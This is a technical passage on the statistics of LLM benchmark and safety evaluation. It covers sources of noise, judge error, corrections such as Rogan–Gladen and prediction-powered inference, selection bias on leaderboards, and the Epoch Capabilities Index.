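Keller and colleagues separate the two sources with a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. They applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. On the table-reading task, the models answered the same question more consistently than on the logical-fallacies task, but their performance varied more from question to question. The mixed model also gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

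Repeated runs help more when the aim is to compare two models. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the item noise cancels if both are given the same test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis doesn't pair the two models' results on each problem. Pairing them and averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that run noise is usually larger than item noise once scores are paired.

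All these formulas assume independent items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this assumption with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary interval was equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

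The classical correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate set of questions, which gives 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Widening the intervals by the square root of this factor restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated designs. Resampling whole templates within the test worked less well, giving 85% coverage with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, resampling whole repositories gave zero coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because there were no other repositories to draw from.

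On small tests, the usual 95% intervals also contain the true accuracy less often than they should. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 independent questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, and both methods did worse on smaller tests.

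Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. Like Fieller's method, the Wilson interval contains every candidate value that passes a test. It includes an accuracy p if the observed score is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, so a model with 100 right answers out of 100 gets an interval from 96.3% to 100%. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 99%, the Wilson interval covers 92% of the time, compared with 63% for the usual formula, but honest coverage requires at least 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% at every accuracy and covers 98% of the time here. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide for ordinary use, but for a safety threshold the guarantee may justify the extra width.

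### Judges

Messing's safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to requests in hazardous areas such as violent crime and self-harm. Messing used four models' answers to 36 requests and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items. Three language models judged each item eight times under every combination of five prompts and three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The 50,760 judgments cost about $12.

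The judges agreed on most items and rated 94% of the answers safe. Even so, an April 2026 version of the paper attributes 43.9% of the total variance to the interaction between items and judges, and less than 5% each to prompt wording and temperature. A later version attributes 43.8% to judges and 16.7% to the item-by-judge interaction. Judges are the main problem in both versions, but the remedies differ because adding items reduces the interaction component and leaves the judge component unchanged. The April version recommends more items or more judges, and estimates that doubling the items would cut the variance by 38.7%. The later version finds that adding judges helps most.

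Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only 3% more. These projections rest on three judges, so the percentages are much less certain than they look.

Differences between judges can cause most of the error in an average score even when they affect individual grades less than differences between items do. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between conversations were the largest source of variance in individual grades on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that judges grade from 1 to 10. Averaging over the 80 conversations divides that variance by 80, so with one judge, differences in leniency between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance of the benchmark score.

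If one judge grades every model, its overall leniency cancels when we compare them. What remains is the system-by-judge interaction, the tendency of a judge to favour particular models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that this limits the reliability ratio of any benchmark with one judge. As the number of items grows without limit, the ratio approaches:

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

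Anand estimated these components from 350,000 judgments, most of them on 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). The limit for MT-Bench items was 0.60 with nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current ones, so it depends heavily on which judges count as plausible choices. The limit also falls when the systems are close in quality, just as reliability fell for the newest models in the earlier leaderboard example.

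Changing the grading method can make scores much more reliable. On matched MT-Bench material, a reliability of 0.8 required 18 judges under a generic instruction, but three with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the single-judge limit rose to 0.99. However, they favoured the first answer by 8.6 percentage points, so evaluators should present each pair in both orders. Anand criticises Messing's approach for treating items rather than systems as what is being measured, and Messing acknowledges that the decomposition omits interactions between systems and judges.

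### Coverage on real data

Messing tested the corrected intervals by repeatedly drawing small samples from large evaluations. One evaluation used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three language models graded the answers under five prompt wordings, and Messing treated the mean over all 15 combinations as the true value. Ordinary intervals from a single combination contained this value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The corrected intervals contained it at least 95% of the time.

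That success is partly a result of the test's design. The corrected intervals allow for new judges and prompts, but the "truth" is an average over the same 15 combinations, so the intervals were bound to cover it too often. The test also gives little evidence about whether the judges are right, and human votes are better evidence of that. Averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges graded answers on a scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

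The results are less dramatic for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge. In simulations with a pool of 200 questions, ordinary intervals contained the true value in 91 to 93% of cases, and corrected ones in at least 98%. Using the budget for more questions first, then more prompts, halved the typical error compared with standard practice. Messing also reports that the ordinary standard error is 57% smaller than the corrected one, but the correction includes differences between the models tested, which are irrelevant to the uncertainty of one model's score.

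The measured effect of prompts on MMLU scores depends on which prompts are included. Messing excluded one wording that did not tell models to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the average score's variance to 70%. Excluding a defective prompt seems right for measuring knowledge, but an evaluator has to decide which prompts to include before applying any formula.

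### Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. A model needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. The leaderboard's 95% intervals reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses in the intervals, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. The interaction between model and harness alone had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models run under the same harness, this interaction contributes a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points, to the difference between their scores.

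The published intervals are correct for benchmark accuracy with a given harness, which may be what matters to a company that will use the same harness on very similar tasks. Requiring intervals not to overlap is also a stricter standard than significance, since two intervals can overlap slightly when the difference between the scores is significant.

Agents with neighbouring ranks are the hardest to tell apart. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a separate analysis of the leaderboard posted on the forum LessWrong, resampled tasks and found no significant difference between 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs, compared with only 23% of all 325 pairs. The leaderboard is therefore much better at separating strong agents from weak ones than at picking the best of the top few. The choice of harness also made a large difference in some cases, such as 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

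Hardware also affects scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model with the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strictly enforced limits. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, but generous limits also let the model use solutions that need a lot of memory. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Messing's intervals do not include this source of error.

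### What developers and benchmarks report

Intervals based only on reruns are common. According to Messing, the benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench and the evaluation company Vals.ai report error from repeated runs, while SWE-bench and Tau-bench report scores without intervals. For the intervals in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and warns that this can make the intervals too narrow. In the 200-question example, a rerun-only interval based on ten runs would use a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 points for generalized accuracy.

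Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Depending on who coded the papers, 46 to 67% reported any kind of uncertainty. Anand also recovered 60 improvements in judged scores from published papers, and the median was 0.28 points on a 0–5 scale. At their usual size, the benchmarks could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.41 to 1.24 points.

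### Choosing the best of many submissions

The noise described so far is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but if a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best result, noise is more likely to have raised the published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

If K variants are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the true value on average by σ times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. That expected maximum is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The ordinary 95% interval around the best score also contains the true value less than 95% of the time. With 27 variants, it does so only about half the time (0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.50), because it misses whenever any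 of the 27 errors exceeds 1.96σ.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores is exploiting ordinary noise. The intervals extended about 21 points each way, so the best of 27 equally good variants with the same uncertainty would score about 21 points too high on average.

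The size of the gain in practice is unclear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Its simulated variants also differ in true skill, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. Messing considers noise alone and projects that, with 3,464 votes per model (the median at launch), choosing the best of 27 variants would add 10 points under human voting. If a single language model with one prompt replaced the voters, the gain would be 41 points, because more matches do not reduce the noise from the choice of judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would lower the gain to 7 points.

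Developers could correct for selection by disclosing how many variants they tested. With 27 variants, an interval of 3.11 standard errors each way, instead of 1.96, has at least 95% coverage for whichever one they choose. Testing the winner again with new votes is simpler and needs no wider interval. Under the policy that Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This prevents developers from releasing a different model from the one tested, but the selection bias remains unless new votes replace the votes used to pick the winner.

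### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Generalizability theory treats the items as a sample from the right population. If many items are defective, a new sample of the same kind will have similar defects, and the interval will be centred on the wrong value. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and fixed 19.

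Averaging over judges has the same limitation. If all the judges make the same mistake, adding more judges makes the average more consistent but doesn't remove the mistake. Correcting it requires human-labelled answers. The items may also leave out part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete estimates. In psychologists' terms, the corrected interval addresses reliability (whether a repeated measurement would give a similar result) but not validity (whether the test measures the right thing).

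When a score is used to estimate latent capability θ, the choice of benchmark is another source of error, and a single score samples only one benchmark. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks implies that 21% of the variance in scores across models comes from something other than θ, if all the benchmarks are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated. On a leaderboard where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an error of about 9 points, nearly three times the standard error of 3.2 points for one run of 200 questions. More items, prompts, runs and judges would remove only part of this error. Reducing the rest requires scores from other benchmarks, which the Epoch Capabilities Index combines into a single scale.

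## A safety rate graded by an imperfect judge

In a safety test, the judging errors that remain after averaging over judges can be larger than the failure rate being measured. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 risky requests, and a judge model labels each answer safe or unsafe, flagging 5% as unsafe. The evaluator wants to know the true failure rate π, the share of answers that careful human reviewers would call unsafe.

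The judge's sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of safe answers it passes. Suppose Se is 0.80 and Sp is 0.97.

Error in a yes/no variable cannot be classical, because it depends on the true value. If unsafe counts as 1 and safe as 0, the judge can only score an unsafe answer too low or a safe one too high. The average error here is −0.20 among unsafe answers and +0.03 among safe ones. Statisticians call this misclassification, and unlike classical error, it does not average out of a failure rate. With this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel only if 13% of answers are unsafe. The flagged rate is too high if the true share is below 13% and too low if it is above.

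### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged rate q consists of the unsafe answers that the judge catches and the safe answers that it wrongly flags:

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With q = 0.05 this is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. Of the 10,000 answers, about 260 are unsafe and the judge catches 208 of them. It also flags 292 safe answers, so most of the 500 flags are false alarms. The result depends heavily on the specificity:

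| Specificity (sensitivity 0.80, 5% flagged) | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.98 | 3.8% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.96 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.95, false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 0.94, the formula gives a negative rate, which means the assumed error rates are wrong or the sample was unusual. Sensitivity matters less. With specificity at 0.97, raising sensitivity from 0.6 to 1.0 only lowers the corrected rate from 3.5% to 2.1%.

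### Uncertainty about the judge

Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that humans have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which has one term for each source of uncertainty:

Var(π) = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the human-labelled set. Suppose humans label 600 randomly chosen answers and find 584 safe and 16 unsafe. The corrected rate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 4.6%. The interval around the raw flagged rate, 4.6% to 5.4%, is much shorter and lies almost entirely above the corrected interval.

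Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 80% of the variance, because nearly all the answers are safe and a small error in the false alarm rate applies to all of them. Even unlimited judge labels would only reduce the standard error to 0.96 points. (If Se + Sp − 1 could itself be close to zero, the evaluator needs a Fieller set.)

Calibration sets are often smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not, and estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 was right on 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, which gives an exact 95% interval for specificity of 91% to 99%. In the safety example, that range would allow any failure rate from zero to about 5%. The study accounted for this uncertainty by drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds. This method works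 less well if the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled set, because every round then draws 100% for both values. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

### Tests of coverage

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels split equally between the two kinds. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates between 0 and 100%. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every rate.

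They also estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons as labels. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair and two judges. It used 10% of the human votes as labels and aimed for 90% coverage. Across 1,000 splits, coverage of the raw intervals ranged from nearly 100% down to zero. Rogan–Gladen intervals had 100% coverage, but they averaged 76 to 96 points long and so ruled out almost nothing. The best methods had close to 90% coverage and lengths of 27 to 30 points. But without a judge, the usual formula would have given an interval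 of 23 to 26 points from the same 41 to 49 human votes.

The correction therefore works, but the human labels alone are sometimes more precise. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge with unlimited test answers is more precise than those labels. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer helps only if the true rate is between 6% and 94%, and one that is right 99% of the time helps only if the rate is above about 1%. In the running example, the human labels alone have a standard error of 0.65 points, compared with 1.0 for the correction. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the judge would need a specificity of about 0.988 for the corrected estimate to be as precise as the human labels.

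### Certifying a rate below a threshold

A regulator may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a flagged rate. If exactly 5% of answers were unsafe, the judge would flag 0.03 + 0.77 × 0.05 = 6.85% on average. The test subtracts a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty about the judge, which here lowers the cutoff to 5.4%. The observed flagged rate is 5%, so the model passes. For a limit of 4%, the cutoff is 4.7% and the model fails. Like Fieller's method, the test never divides by Se + Sp − 1.

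In experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, Feng and colleagues found that the test rarely certified a model it should have rejected. When the judge was good, the test certified safe models more often than a test using only human labels. It always did worse than a hypothetical test given the judge's exact error rates.

Feng and colleagues guarantee that the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 5% plus terms that shrink as the numbers of labelled safe and unsafe answers grow. Those terms may not be small with 16 unsafe answers. They also warn that the normal approximation can fail when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. A crude version takes a 98.3% one-sided bound for each of the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity, and combines the least favourable values. If the judge caught 13 of the 16 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged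 17 of the 584 safe ones, this gives an upper limit of nearly 8% on the failure rate. The exact upper limit from the 600 human labels alone is about 4%.

An evaluator might instead assume limits on the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together by constrained maximum likelihood. If the judge's specificity is between 0.96 and 0.98 and its sensitivity is between 0.7 and 0.9, a flagged rate of 5% implies a failure rate between 1.2% and 4.4%. The evaluator can narrow that range with human labels but not with more judge labels.

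### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's flagged rate on all the answers and adds the average of the human label minus the judge label on the labelled subset. In the 600 labelled answers, the judge flags 30 and humans call 16 unsafe, a difference of −2.3 percentage points. The judge flags 5% of all the answers, so the estimate is 5% − 2.3% = 2.7%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test.

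A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge average on all answers − judge average on labelled answers)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value here is about 0.4. Chen and colleagues prove that with yes/no labels and the best λ, no other standard estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. In the running example, with 10,000 judge labels and 600 human labels, the methods compare as follows:

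| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.00 |
| PPI | 0.78 |
| Human labels alone | 0.65 |
| PPI++ | 0.54 |
| Weighted estimate, with extra labels for flagged answers | 0.40 |

With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ multiplies the number of human labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. Here ρ is 0.56, so the saving is about a third. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the bias can save more than half the labels. In a safety test, this limit applies whenever the judge makes mistakes more often than the model gives unsafe answers, so a safer model needs a more accurate judge to avoid it. The limit applies in this example, because the judge is wrong on 3.4% of answers and the model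 gives unsafe answers 2.6% of the time.

That limit applies when evaluators choose answers to label at random. They can get a more precise estimate by labelling a larger share of the flagged answers, where unsafe ones are concentrated, and weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Labelling about 160 flagged and 440 unflagged answers gives the estimate in the last row of the table, which is as precise as one from 1,600 random human labels. Evaluators still label mostly unflagged answers because the 52 unsafe ones that the judge missed are scattered among 9,500 unflagged answers.

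PPI++ can also do worse than human labels alone, because evaluators have to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on n human labels only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.04 for 600. Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the average also makes the intervals too short. On protein-structure data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals from 20 labels contained the true average only 87% of the time. Choosing λ on one half of the labels and estimating on the other, then swapping the halves, restored the coverage.

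Rare failures create a worse problem. If the true rate is 2.6%, a random sample of 100 human labels has a 7% chance of including no unsafe answer. PPI++ then sets λ to zero and estimates a failure rate of zero, and the standard interval has zero width.

### Reusing human labels

Labelling new answers for every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse an old calibration set. PPI is then biased if the old answers had a different failure rate. Suppose 10% of them were unsafe and the judge would have flagged 10.7%. PPI would subtract only the 0.7-point difference and estimate the new model's failure rate at 4.3% instead of 2.6%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 2.6%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but it requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the old and new models' answers.

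That assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its value of Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The results for Gemma's lead were:

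| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error larger because it divides any mismatch by Se + Sp − 1. PPI++ estimated the direction correctly, but its interval did not contain the true lead. On mathematics questions, the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead even though the two models were practically tied and the judge's estimated quality did not differ significantly between them.

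In a safety test, a change in writing style could have the same effect. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of a new model's safe answers, but the correction still assumes 3%, a true failure rate of 2.6% is estimated as 5.1%. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model. Having people label a random sample of each tested model's answers is safer still, because PPI then doesn't rely on anything measured on another model.

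### Several judges and no human labels

Three judges can in principle reveal the failure rate without any human labels, if their errors are independent given the truth. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed this kind of model in 1979, and the three pass/fail tests of children in an earlier section used the same idea. For yes/no labels the calculation is short. Write J₁, J₂ and J₃ for the three judges' values of Se + Sp − 1. Their labels then satisfy:

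- c₁₂ = J₁J₂ π(1 − π), and likewise for the other two pairs
- c₁₂₃ = J₁J₂J₃ π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)

Here c₁₂ is the covariance of two judges' labels, and c₁₂₃ is the average product of all three labels' deviations from their means. Dividing the square of c₁₂₃ by the product of the three covariances cancels the judges' quality:

K = c₁₂₃² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

It follows that π(1 − π) = 1/(K + 4). With three judges like the one in the example, each covariance is 0.0150 and c₁₂₃ is 0.01095, so K is about 35.5 and π is either 2.6% or 97.4%. As with the children's tests, we cannot tell from the votes which group is which. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the labelling that agrees better with majority votes.

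The formula can be wrong when the judges' errors are not independent. Suppose all three judges wrongly flag the same 1% of safe answers, perhaps frank but harmless medical advice, while each judge's overall specificity stays at 0.97. The formula then gives a failure rate of 3.4% instead of 2.6%, because it counts most of the shared false alarms as unsafe answers. It also estimates the judges' sensitivity at 0.87 instead of 0.80. As with the three benchmarks in the first section, we can't detect the problem from the data. Shared misses are more dangerous, because if another 1% of answers are harmful in a way that no judge recognises, the votes look the same as if those answers were safe.

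Language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones on a general benchmark and 2.9 on safety data. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the shared errors, so a more varied panel may not help much.

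*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also found items on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label, but points out that some items may simply be harder than others. This affects the explanation more than the remedy, because differences in difficulty among answers with the same true label also violate independence. (If judges err more on unsafe answers than on safe ones, their errors cluster somewhat even when the assumption holds, so these figures are not a direct test of it.)

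*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume that judges err independently, because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. Without any restriction on the judges, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with their votes, and only limits on their errors that come from outside the votes can narrow the range. Human labels for a random subset are more useful. With them, PPI can treat the panel's majority vote as a single judge, and its estimate stays unbiased however much the judges' errors overlap.

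### No observed failures

Now suppose that a perfect judge finds no unsafe answer in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is π, the probability of this is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, a failure rate of 1% is still possible. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce 10,000 unsafe answers. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million.

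Even if humans check every flag and find only false alarms, the evaluator has to allow for failures that the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity is known to be 0.80, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. If the judge cannot recognise some kind of failure at all, the trials give no bound on how common that kind is.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 requests are 30 variants of each of ten templates, and the model always responds the same way to every variant of a template, there are only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%.

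The bound applies only to the distribution from which the evaluator drew the requests. It doesn't cover requests in another language, longer tasks, or users who keep rewording a request until the model complies. It also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

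## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one capability scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on one scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, estimates every model's capability together with the difficulty of every benchmark. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and its core is one equation:

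expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, which earlier sections called θ. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which a model scores 50% on average. The slope α_b sets how fast the score rises around that point, so it corresponds to a factor loading.

Epoch's documentation compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes only 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 sharply but barely distinguishes between models far above that level, which all score near 100%, or between models far below it, which all score near 0%.

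The curve comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams in which not all pupils answer the same questions. In IRT, the curve gives the probability that a person answers one question correctly. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question with partial credit, so the slope depends partly on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The curve is steeper when they are all about equally hard.

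### Joining incomplete tables

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. The equation can bridge the gaps through models that took more than one benchmark. Suppose both benchmarks in this table have a slope of 0.1:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

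The log-odds of 73% are about 1, and dividing by the slope puts B 10 points above A. On benchmark 2, C is 10 points above B. So C is 20 points above A, although they share no benchmark. Benchmark 2 is also 20 points harder than benchmark 1.

Every link adds error. If each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the gap between A and B has a standard error of about 3.2 capability points, and the gap between A and C about 4.6. The slopes matter too. If benchmark 2 really had a slope of 0.05, C would be 20 points above B instead of 10. Estimating slopes takes several models that overlap on several benchmarks, which is why Epoch only includes a model if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. (A later section on prices considers what happens when the linking benchmark is contaminated.)

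As in any latent-variable model, the scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Under this normalisation, the two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Suppose that, before rescaling, each model's capability has an independent standard error of 1 point. A model at 173 is more than twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is, so rescaling magnifies errors in the anchors. The model's standard error becomes 2.6 points, which gives a 90% interval of 168.7 to 177.3. For a model at 170, the interval is 166.0 to 174.0.

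These intervals overlap heavily, but the anchors' errors shift both models' scores in the same direction and nearly cancel in the difference. The 3-point gap has a standard error of 1.4, so the probability that the first model is ahead is about 98%. The uncertainty of the difference is therefore the right one to use when comparing two models.

### How score noise becomes capability noise

The error in capability equals the error in the score divided by the steepness of the curve at that point, which is α·p(1 − p) for an expected score p. If α is 0.1 (an invented value), a score error of 0.05 becomes a capability error of 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.25) = 2 points at a score of 50%, and 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.0475), or about 10.5 points, at 95%.

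Epoch does not assume that the score error is equally large everywhere. In its model the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(p(1 − p)), where σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at a score of 50%. Here is the capability error under both assumptions, with σ_b = 0.05:

| Expected score | Constant score error | Epoch's score error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 4.6 |
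| 99% | 50.5 | 10.1 |

Which column is more accurate depends on the source of the error. Sampling error shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100%, as Epoch assumes, but error from a faulty answer key need not. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a nearly perfect model may score 94%, and the curve would then assign it a much lower capability than it has. The fit can partly compensate by adjusting the benchmark's slope and difficulty, but it has no parameter for a ceiling below 100%.

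Dividing by α·p(1 − p) is only a rough approximation when the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model scores 95% with an error of 5 percentage points either way, the lower end of 90% puts it 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and the upper end of 100% puts it infinitely far above. A proper interval is therefore lopsided. In one table from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154.0 and an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends almost twice as far upward as downward, as expected when a model is close to the top of many of its benchmarks.

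In IRT, test information is one over the squared standard error of the capability estimate, and it sums across benchmarks if their errors are independent. Under Epoch's noise model, a benchmark contributes roughly α²p(1 − p) / (4σ_b²). With the invented values above, four benchmarks at 50% give a total of 1 and a standard error of 1 point. Matching that precision would take about eleven benchmarks at 90%. An evaluator who wants a precise estimate for a new model should look for benchmarks on which it scores about 50%, but these keep becoming scarce for the leading models.

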